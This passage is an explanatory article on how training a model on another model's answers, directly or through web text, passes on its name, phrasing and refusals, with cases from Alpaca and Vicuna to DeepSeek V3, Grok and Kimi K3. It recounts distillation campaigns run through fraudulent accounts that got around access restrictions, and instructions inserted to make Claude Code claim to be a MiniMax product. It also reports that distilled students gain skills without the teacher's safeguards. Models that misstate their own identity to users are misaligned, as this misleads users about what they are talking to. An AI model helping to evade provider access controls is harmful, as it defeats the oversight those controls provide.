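# How training on another model's answers passes on its name, style and behaviour

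## How one model's answers become another model's training data

Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are large language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Given some words, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by picking one token after another. Developers of other assistants often train them on text from ChatGPT, Claude or another rival, and some of the resulting models say they are ChatGPT or Claude when a user asks what they are. A *wrong name* is a reply in which a model claims to be a model that it is not, or to come from a company that did not make it.

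People disagree about what it proves when a model calls itself by another model's name. Some see it as a sign that many kinds of habits pass quickly from one model to the next. Others think ordinary web text is enough to explain it. Since late 2022 the web has filled up with ChatGPT's writing and with talk about ChatGPT, so a model that learns from the web picks up the ChatGPT character as one *persona* among many. A persona is a character from the training text that a suitable context can call up. A third group accepts that copying happens but thinks little beyond style carries over. The dispute is about *traits*, meaning any stable habits of a model, such as the name it gives itself, its phrasing, what it refuses, and its opinions and preferences. To judge the dispute, one has to know where in a model's training another model's text comes in.

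### Pretraining and post-training

Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with fine-tuning on *instruction data*, which pairs requests with good answers. *Self-Instruct* (2022) defines each item as an instruction in plain language with one or more examples of input and output. The input may be empty, since an instruction like "write an essay about school safety" is already a complete request. If a model wrote the answers, the data are *synthetic*. Later steps train the model on pairs of better and worse answers, or reward it for answers that pass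 a check.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an idea of how pretraining and post-training compare in size, because its developers published the data for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The post-training data come to 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), so pretraining used about 130 times as much data. For the largest model, producing the finished base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

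The line between pretraining and post-training is blurred. Between them, the Olmo team added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens and deliberately included instruction data and worked-out reasoning. A base model may therefore have learned from many assistant-style answers before post-training starts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as a baseline unaffected by such answers.

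### Distillation, with and without the teacher's probabilities

*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of another, the *teacher*. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its classic form, in which the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. They argued that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still one many times higher than it gives "carrot", and the ratio reflects how the teacher has organised its categories. An ordinary label ("car") leaves out this information. To give the small probabilities more influence on the student, they divided the teacher's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, which flattens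 the distribution, and trained the student at the same temperature.

The researchers tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images they used for distillation. After they corrected one setting that made the smaller network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the threes in the test set. It had learned about threes from the probabilities the large network assigned to images of other digits.

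Matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer is impractical for text, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had a machine translation teacher write out translations, then trained the student on them as if they were ordinary data. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. The method worked even though the approximation looks crude, since in one language pair the single translation taken from the teacher accounted, on average, for 1.3 percent of the teacher's total probability.

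Outsiders can normally use only this second form. Researchers call distillation "white-box" if the student's developer can see the teacher's probabilities or internal states, and "black-box" if the developer gets only text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as examples of closed teachers that allow only black-box distillation. These restrictions don't apply inside a company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that the leading developers routinely and legitimately distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also offer distillation as a service, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*.

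### What the student's training rewards

Black-box distillation minimises a simple quantity, the *loss*. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write it as a double sum, over all the teacher's answers and over all the tokens in each answer. In words:

> loss = the sum, over every token of every answer, of −log p_student(next token | request, earlier tokens)

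At each position, the student assigns some probability to the token that the teacher wrote. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the total loss, which raises the probability the student assigns to the teacher's text.

The loss formula has no term for whether an answer is true, or for whether a given token bears on its truth. Suppose a teacher opens 30 percent of its answers with "Certainly!". If the student gives this opening a probability of 1 percent, its average loss on that choice is 1.39 per answer. At 99 percent, the loss is 3.23. It is lowest, at 0.61, when the student's probability is exactly 30 percent. In general, when the answers are random samples from the teacher, the expected loss is a fixed amount that depends only on how varied the teacher's writing is, plus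 a penalty that vanishes only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. With enough sampled text, the student can therefore learn the teacher's probabilities approximately, but only for the kinds of request in the sample.

Whether an answer is correct often depends on a small part of it. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to school maths problems, swapped individual tokens for likely alternatives and let the model continue from there. They counted a token as critical if every swap led to a wrong final answer. Often fewer than 12 percent of tokens were critical. At other positions, the model could write "determine" instead of "calculate", for example, and still reach the right answer. Standard fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so most of the tokens it trains on are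 not critical to the task. When Ruan and colleagues trained on the critical tokens alone, one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 59.2 percent across eleven maths tests, against 52.8 percent with the standard loss. In the main experiments each model learned from its own correct solutions, so nothing passed between different models.

A name is another regularity of this kind. If the teacher's answers to "Who made you?" contain "OpenAI", the loss falls when the student makes "OpenAI" likely in that place, and nothing warns the student's developer that the answer is false when the student gives it. A statement that appears in only three answers hardly changes the weights, compared with a habit that appears in every answer and is reinforced many thousands of times.

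Only experiments can show how the student will respond to requests unlike those in the data, because the loss does not determine how the training generalises. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found that students trained only on correct answers to the same questions still shifted toward their particular teacher's disposition. In the extreme case, called *subliminal learning*, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that shows no sign of it.

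### The direct route

In the *direct route*, a developer deliberately collects a teacher's answers and uses them as a student's instruction data. The developer first gathers requests, from people or from a model. The teacher answers them, usually through the interface (API) that its owner sells to programmers. The developer then discards answers that look wrong or useless, puts the rest into request-and-answer form, and fine-tunes the student on the result. Any paying customer can do this, but at scale the traffic looks odd. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers against its terms, and it describes variations of a single prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

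The first open assistants of 2023 are still the clearest illustrations, though long out of date, because their developers published how they trained them. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Stanford team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model that Meta had just released to researchers, on the output of a teacher model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The team showed the teacher samples from 175 requests and answers that people had written for *Self-Instruct*, and had it produce more. This gave 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five team members, Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher 89. The result surprised the team, which concluded that the two models performed very similarly but acknowledged that the test might be limited in scale and diversity.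 OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models, and the team restricted Alpaca to academic use.

Alpaca also picked up a trait that nobody had asked for. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which the team attributed to text-davinci-003's short answers.

*Vicuna* (2023) followed within weeks, from a group of universities publishing as LMSYS. It used about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. Real users had written the requests, and the conversations ran over several turns. LMSYS split long conversations into segments, filtered out some poor or inappropriate material, and fine-tuned LLaMA on the rest, which cost about $300 for the 13-billion-parameter version. The loss was computed only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so Vicuna learned to write like ChatGPT rather than its users. Its answers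 were longer and better organised than Alpaca's. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two datasets differ in both the requests and the models that answered them, but in both cases the form of the answers followed the source. LMSYS also warned in its announcement that Vicuna might not identify itself accurately.

Microsoft's Orca, from later in 2023, was similarly trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its training data relied on step-by-step explanations, whereas Alpaca's had short replies.

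### The web route

One model's answers can reach another's training data by the *web route* without anyone intending it. A user pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum, or a business fills its site with chatbot-written articles. A crawler then copies the page into an archive. Common Crawl, the best-known public archive, takes several snapshots of the web a year. A developer extracts the text, removes duplicates and pages that fail quality filters, and pretrains the next model on what is left. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an open dataset from 2024, contains 15 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text processed in this way.

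While building FineWeb, the Hugging Face team counted some expressions that ChatGPT often uses in each snapshot, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly level until a crawl from spring 2023, then rose steeply. People write "delve" too, so the count is only a proxy for the amount of ChatGPT text. "As a large language model" is stronger evidence because assistants use it to describe themselves, and later models learn from the text that contains it.

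Recent estimates of how much of the web is machine-written differ by more than a factor of two. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) ran one detector over English-language pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of them, and in over a third of those that had appeared since ChatGPT's release. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) put the share at about 24 percent in August 2026, counting text that AI had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for detector errors. The gap must come from the sampling and corrections rather than the languages covered, because they found AI text to be more common in English than elsewhere. Their measurement is the more careful one, and it also shows the share growing by about 8 percentage points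 a year.

Neither figure measures the share of AI text in any model's training data. AI text is most common on sites with few links (27.5 percent of pages in the least connected tier, 11.6 percent in the most connected), and filtering can remove most of a dataset, as in one stricter version of FineWeb that dropped 92 percent of the original. Most of these AI-written pages are articles and sales copy, which don't follow a user's request or include an assistant introducing itself. A pretraining corpus also mixes the output of many models with much human writing, so no single teacher dominates it as text-davinci-003 dominated Alpaca's data.

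### Mixed cases

Plenty of real training data fits neither description, because developers publish collections of model answers that others download. The Stanford team released Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In the summer of 2023, LMSYS released 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, its site for comparing models, and followed in September with a much larger set, LMSYS-Chat-1M. A developer who fine-tunes on such a file is taking the direct route, even without sending the teacher a request. The same file can also end up in a crawl if someone copies it onto an ordinary web page.

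Synthetic text used in pretraining also falls between the two routes. For NVIDIA, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, built a pretraining corpus from Common Crawl that includes model-written rephrasings of web text. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of open models for Portuguese, describes supplementing the web corpus with text from three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The largest wrote the hard material, such as detailed reasoning for maths problems, and the smallest wrote structured summaries of low-quality web pages. In these cases the developers chose the teacher, as on the direct route, but they added its text to pretraining, alongside trillions of tokens of web-style text, rather than using it as instruction data at the end.

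One student can also have several teachers, used at different stages and in different roles. For example, one may generate text and another rewrite it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes that real training pipelines may work this way, though its own tests use only one teacher per student. It also notes that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. Traits can then pass through several models, so a model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned the name from a teacher that was itself trained on ChatGPT's answers, and the model's developer may never have sent OpenAI a request.

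## The view that wrong names reveal a fast channel

A student can only have learned a wrong name from text, however many models the name has passed through. People who see wrong names as strong evidence argue that when a model calls itself ChatGPT or Claude, its developer probably trained it on that assistant's answers. They argue that the student picked up the other patterns in those answers during the same training run. The name would then be a sign that the student also has the teacher's other habits, perhaps including its refusals and opinions.

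The best argument for this view is that a name should be hard to pass on. Assistants rarely state their names while writing code or solving maths problems, so only a small part of the data contains the name. Developers also want to remove it, because it is embarrassing when a product introduces itself as a competitor's. If the name still gets through, then habits that appear in nearly every answer, and that nobody thought to filter out, should get through more easily.

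The same fact can also count against the view. A commenter on *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a LessWrong forum post about tests of several assistants, pointed out that a developer could simply replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the data. They concluded that wrong names probably have some stranger cause than plain copying.

The direct route would be fast because a habit can enter at post-training, which took only days for Olmo 3. On the web route, a habit can reach a new model only after a crawl and then that model's pretraining. Collecting the answers can also be quick. Anthropic says it released a new model while the Chinese company MiniMax was collecting Claude's answers, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If so, a habit that first appeared in that version of Claude could have been in MiniMax's data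 the next day.

### The early open models and DeepSeek V3

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, another LessWrong post, recalls that basically all models called themselves ChatGPT very early on. Some of the early assistants, such as Vicuna, had certainly learned from ChatGPT's answers. But the post attributes the wrong names to ChatGPT being the only real-world example of an AI assistant, which left models with little other basis for naming themselves. Both explanations predict that an assistant from 2023 will call itself ChatGPT, so the early cases aren't evidence for one over the other. The same is true of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which cited OpenAI's policy in a refusal in late 2023.

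Wrong names got wider attention with DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. When a user asked what model it was, V3 answered that it was ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. On 27 December the AI researcher Lucas Beyer reported trying this eight times and getting ChatGPT's name in five replies and V3's own name in three. The true rate is very uncertain with only eight tries (a 95 percent interval runs from about 31 to 86 percent), but the error clearly recurred.

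The name mattered because V3 cost so little to train, about $5.6 million according to Neowin, against $100 million for GPT-4. If DeepSeek had used OpenAI's answers, OpenAI had in effect paid for part of V3's development. CNBC made this connection within days, judging by a summary in the commentary *DeekSeek v3 the six million dollar model*.

Later reports showed that the name depended on how people asked. In TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT*, a writer asked DeepSeek's chatbot whether it was smarter than Gemini, and it called itself ChatGPT several times in a long reply. The writer thought this could be a smoking gun. When another editor asked directly whether it was ChatGPT, it said no and called itself DeepSeek-V3. A developer could produce this pattern by training the model to answer the direct question correctly and leaving the rest of the data alone. On the fast-channel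 view, the indirect replies are therefore more revealing, because they show habits the developer didn't correct.

Still, V3 is a weak case for the direct route. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, and by 2024 the web held a great deal of ChatGPT's writing, so V3 could have picked up the name there. Beyer said only that the wrong name gave a rough idea of part of V3's training data, which would be true on either route. Just Security reports that it was OpenAI that accused DeepSeek of collecting its answers on purpose, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs.

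### Moonshot's Kimi models

*Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that Kimi K2.5, one of the Kimi models from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude when a user typed "hi". By 6 March 2026, the habit was well enough known that China-US Focus mentioned Kimi saying "Hi, I'm Claude" in the subtitle of *The Identity Crisis* (2026).

This case is harder to explain by a general impression of what assistants are called. A model with only that impression should say "ChatGPT", the oldest and best-known name, or vary between names. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, treats the consistency of DeepSeek V3's and Kimi's answers as support for distillation, and contrasts them with models whose answers are incoherent.

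Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* asked the model ten times who it was, with no instructions about its identity. It said Kimi six times and Claude four times. By 18 July the story had reached the Vietnamese press, where GenK's *Kimi K3 của Trung Quốc bất ngờ tự nhận là Claude* (2026) reported suspicions that Moonshot had distilled Claude. The first paper repeated its test through the same service on 20 July, and K3 gave its own name all ten times. If K3 had still been claiming to be Claude 40 percent of the time, the chance of ten replies without such a claim would have been about 0.6 percent. The paper suspects that Moonshot had applied a fix on its servers.

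Wrong names are a less reliable test because they can disappear so quickly. A developer can remove the name in a few days without undoing anything else the student learned, so a model that names itself correctly may still have a teacher's other habits. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Moonshot planned to release K3's weights on 27 July. Before the release, outsiders could only question whatever Moonshot's servers were running.

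In September 2026 this became a serious problem, because Anthropic offered another reason why Kimi might say "Claude". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and displayed the replies as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, most of them to its Opus models. In those conversations the customer was talking to Claude, so a reply giving that name would have been correct and would prove nothing about Kimi's training.

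But forwarding is unlikely to explain everything about K3. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* summarises a study in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt started K3's replies for it and let it continue. K3 produced dated identifiers for particular Claude versions, which real Claude models never give when they describe themselves. This suggests that the identifiers came from something K3 had learned about Claude, rather than from Claude answering in its place.

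### Evidence that companies collected Claude's answers

The wrong names would mean much less without separate evidence that developers had collected the answers. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic. On 23 February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 September it accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger figures. The table shows the figures it gave for individual companies, nearly all of which are minimums.

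| Company (models) | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | none | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
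| Xiaomi (MiMo) | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | none | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. Even DeepSeek's total from February, the smallest in the table, is almost three times the size of Alpaca's dataset. If we assume for illustration that an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, Moonshot's 23 million would come to 23 billion tokens, about half of all the post-training data for Olmo 3. The amount of text therefore doesn't count against the fast-channel view.

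But not every exchange becomes a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and also had Claude judge other models' answers. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader too, according to the February announcement. If a student's developer uses only the grades, the student learns which answers Claude prefers without training on Claude's words. This might pass on preferences, but it could not pass on Claude's name or phrasing.

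According to Anthropic, collectors also focused on reasoning, coding and *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. An assistant rarely needs to introduce itself in such work. Moonshot's forwarded requests are a more plausible source for the name, because they came from ordinary customers, some of whom presumably said hello or asked what they were talking to. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. So forwarding could have produced the wrong name first in replies written by Claude and later in Kimi's own.

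The US government has also accused Moonshot of distillation. On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes his post. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, and joked that training a frontier model in that time would be a world record.

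Xia's reply is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable's answers, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that Moonshot used them in the last stage of training. Fifteen days is longer than Olmo 3's post-training took, though K3 is a far larger model and Moonshot would have had to collect the answers first. The reply also doesn't rule out that Moonshot used older Claude models, which had been available for much longer.

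On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and called this the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement. They also linked particular students to particular teachers, saying that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on a "significant" amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

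The agencies say in the advisory that MiniMax inserted instructions meant to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, identify as a MiniMax product. If a teacher answers under the student's name, the student can learn the teacher's habits from text that already contains the right name.

### Interests and missing evidence

Anthropic sells Claude in competition with the companies it accuses. In its February announcement, it also renewed its call for the US government to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. It argued that these companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and that this strengthens the case for export controls. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that leading American AI companies have pressed policymakers to make their models harder to copy.

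The US government is also a party to the dispute. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records China's response to American threats of investigations and sanctions. Evidence of large-scale copying helps justify such measures. Moonshot has the opposite interest because it denies the copying and presents K3 as the product of its own research.

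The accusations may be true, but outsiders can check very little of the evidence. Anthropic described how it attributed the traffic, for example by matching details in the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the logs. CyberScoop reported that Kratsios gave no details of how the government had learned about K3. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) found researchers objecting to this lack of evidence. SCSP, a Washington think tank sympathetic to the American companies' concerns, likewise describes the company figures in its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* as allegations from the provider, not independently verified counts. Those figures include a June accusation that Alibaba conducted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in Anthropic's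 September report, so the two totals can't be added.

Anthropic's counts deserve more trust than its claims about what happened to the answers, because it can see the requests that reach its own servers but its rivals train their models elsewhere. It did sometimes have a partial view of the training. It says SenseTime, another of the seven companies, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. This is reasonable evidence that these companies trained on Claude's answers, though it doesn't show how much of any finished model came from those answers.

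The claim that K3 learned from Fable is less well supported. Anthropic is best placed to confirm it, but its September report, published two days after the agencies' advisory, names only the Opus models in its account of Moonshot. The report says that just one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, and the only company it describes as trying to use Fable is Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have sources that Anthropic lacks or chose not to discuss.

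The advisory's account of DeepSeek also contains a mistake about dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, its first well-known reasoning model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after both V3 and R1, so they can't explain why V3 was calling itself ChatGPT in December 2024. DeepSeek kept releasing updates to V3, so the agencies may have confused the dates rather than invented the activity.

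### The inference in steps

The argument from a wrong name to a fast channel has the steps below. The DeepSeek and Kimi cases don't settle the steps marked with an asterisk, so those steps need further evidence.

1. A model says that it is another company's assistant, and the reply comes from the model itself.
2. Its developer didn't want this reply, so the model learned it as a by-product of its training text.
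3. The text that taught it the name consisted of the other assistant's own answers.*
4. Those answers had many other regular features, and the training loss rewarded the student for reproducing them as well.
5. The student therefore has other traits of the teacher, and shows them on requests unlike those in the data.*
6. The web could not have passed on the name and the other traits as quickly.*
7. A wrong name is therefore a sign of a fast channel through which one model's habits reach another within a single training run.

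Anthropic's figures make it quite likely that Moonshot's training data for Kimi included Claude's answers, but they don't show that the name came from those answers. K3 could have learned to call itself Claude from web pages that discuss Claude or reproduce its conversations, even if Moonshot was also using Claude's answers to teach it programming. To tell which happened, one would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the answers, or find something in the student that appears in the teacher's answers and almost nowhere else.

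The claim that other traits came with the name depends on the comparison between rare and common habits. That comparison works only if a student learns a name the way it learns a turn of phrase, from many repetitions. A model that has already read a great deal about ChatGPT might need only a few examples to adopt the name. The name would then be the easiest trait to pass on, and its adoption would be weak evidence that other traits came with it.

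Anthropic reported in September that models distilled from a frontier model gain ability even in subjects that the collected exchanges hardly touch, including biology and cyberattacks. The fast-channel view predicts this kind of spread. But Anthropic also reported that the safeguards that stop people from misusing Claude do not transfer. If so, a student can acquire a teacher's skills without its safeguards. Some of Claude's safeguards are separate programs that screen requests, which no student could learn from answers. A student could learn refusals, since they are text, but a collector who keeps only useful answers will discard them. Anthropic did not publish the experiments behind these statements, so it isn't clear which safeguards it tested.

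The names "Claude" and "ChatGPT" are poor evidence of a fast channel, because both had been on the web for years by July 2026 and K3 could have learned either there. The dated identifiers in Greenblatt's study are a little better. The example in the post belongs to a version of Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, about eight months before K3's launch. That is still long enough for web pages containing the identifier to be crawled and added to a training set. To show that the direct route was faster, a researcher would need to find a habit that first appeared in a teacher only weeks before the student had it.

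## The view that web text and learned personas explain wrong names

Some researchers and companies think that web text mentioning ChatGPT and Claude is enough to explain why a model gives the wrong name. The trillions of words a model is trained on include many conversations with assistants, along with news stories and complaints about them. The model learns what usually follows the question "Who are you?", and in text written since ChatGPT's release the answer is often "ChatGPT" or a mention of OpenAI. The new model's own name is rare or missing because most of the text is older than the model, so the right answer is unlikely until the developer teaches it in post-training. On this view, a wrong name is the default and can appear even if nobody collected a rival's answers.

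According to *Who do LLMs self identify as*, the default was at first nearly always ChatGPT. As text from other assistants built up, models learned several such characters and where each tends to appear. In Chinese text, for example, an assistant is much more likely to be DeepSeek. Marks and colleagues generalised the idea in their 2026 work on persona selection. In pretraining, a model learns to write in the voice of many different characters. Post-training then picks out and refines one of them, but the others remain available.

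One way to write this down is to treat the model's answer as a weighted mixture of characters:

> P(name | context) = the sum, over all personas, of P(persona | context) × P(name | persona)

The language of a question could affect how often a model gives the wrong name, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before post-training the odds of an assistant being Claude are 1 to 9 in English and 1 to 99 in Chinese, and that post-training multiplies the odds by 1,000 in both languages. The model will then give a wrong name in about 0.9 percent of its English replies and 9 percent of its Chinese ones. The errors are about ten times as common in Chinese because the starting odds were worse, even though post-training had the same effect on the odds in both languages.

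The opinions a model expresses can also depend on the language of the question. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. OpenAI and Anthropic had no obvious reason to train their models to do this, so the most likely source is the Chinese text in the models' training data.

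### Grok and OpenAI's policy

The web explanation first got wide attention in December 2023, just after xAI released Grok to paying users of X. Thalen reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI accused of ripping off ChatGPT* that a security tester, Jax Winterbourne, tried to get Grok to modify malware. Grok refused on the grounds that the request went "against OpenAI's use case policy". It also told another user to contact OpenAI's support team. The Hindu reports that some users began asking whether xAI had built Grok from OpenAI's code.

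Igor Babuschkin, who had worked on Grok at xAI, replied that the web is full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had accidentally picked some up when training Grok on a large amount of web data. Babuschkin said that the team had been very surprised by this, that the problem was very rare, and that future versions wouldn't have it, and denied that xAI had used any of OpenAI's code.

Creative Collaboration's *Elon Musk’s new AI bot, Grok, causes stir* (2023), a reprint of Ars Technica's report, points out that xAI did not deny the behaviour, and the dispute was about its cause. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought it more likely that xAI had fine-tuned Grok on instruction data written by ChatGPT. Best of AI's *Elon Musk’s new AI bot, Grok, causes stir*, a summary of the same report, mentions that this data may have come from open datasets.

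If it did, Willison and Babuschkin gave similar explanations, since a web crawl can pick up copies of such datasets without the developer noticing.

The timing makes Babuschkin's explanation a little harder to accept. ChatGPT was only a year old, and in the FineWeb counts, expressions typical of it don't become sharply more frequent until a crawl from spring 2023. If Grok learned to cite OpenAI's policy from the web alone, it did so from a few months' worth of text. That is possible if the error was as rare as Babuschkin said, since a small amount of text could cause an occasional error. xAI published no error rate, so outsiders couldn't check how rare it was.

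Whoever was right, Grok had picked up more than a name, since it refused in ChatGPT's manner and gave ChatGPT's reason. Grok might have refused to modify malware anyway, so this doesn't prove that the refusal itself came from ChatGPT. But if Babuschkin's account is correct, ordinary web text can pass on at least the wording of a refusal as well as a name.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot have said

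DeepSeek gave much the same explanation as xAI, in more detail. The supplement to its peer-reviewed paper on the reasoning model R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, describes the training data of the base model that R1 and V3 share. In a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says that the base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It adds that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek also says that it did not intentionally include text from OpenAI's models in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining.

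This would explain why V3 called itself ChatGPT, but the statement is only about the base model. The V3 that people used had also been through post-training, and the quoted passage doesn't say who wrote its instruction data. DeepSeek reused some of that data to train R1, so any habits in it could have reached R1 too. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that rates AI companies on openness, gave DeepSeek a score of zero on disclosing how it acquired its data, partly because the account of the steps from V3 to R1 was incomplete.

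DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quoted two outside researchers on this claim. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the rebuttal as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure, but said that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. This is good evidence about how R1 learned to reason, but it has little bearing on why V3 called itself ChatGPT, because a model can learn to reason by trial and error and still learn how to introduce itself from another model's answers.

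The reply from Moonshot's Randy Xia that nobody could build K3 from Fable in 15 days is even less relevant to the wrong names. Xia dates Fable's public release to 1 July 2026. Kimi K2.5 had been calling itself Claude since at least March, so Fable can't have started the habit, whether or not Moonshot used it later.

Some of the outside experts Shen quotes also objected to the accusation against K3, calling it "political" and "reckless" and arguing that nobody owns copyright in a model's output. That legal argument would be just as strong if Moonshot had trained K3 only on Claude's answers. Their complaint that the US government had shown no evidence is more relevant here, but it leaves the question open because it gives no reason to prefer the web explanation.

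All these statements come from companies with something to lose, and admitting to an accident with web data harms a company much less than admitting to deliberate copying. Their denials deserve about as much trust as the accusations. In June 2026, ITBear's *xAI被曝曾利用Claude输出数据训练编码模型，因Anthropic撤销权限转入地下提取* reported that xAI had trained coding models on Claude's outputs and had continued covertly after Anthropic withdrew its access. If so, xAI deliberately copied a rival after blaming an accident in 2023. That is a reason not to rely on xAI's word alone about the first Grok, though it doesn't show that Babuschkin was wrong.

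### Claude calling itself Qwen or DeepSeek

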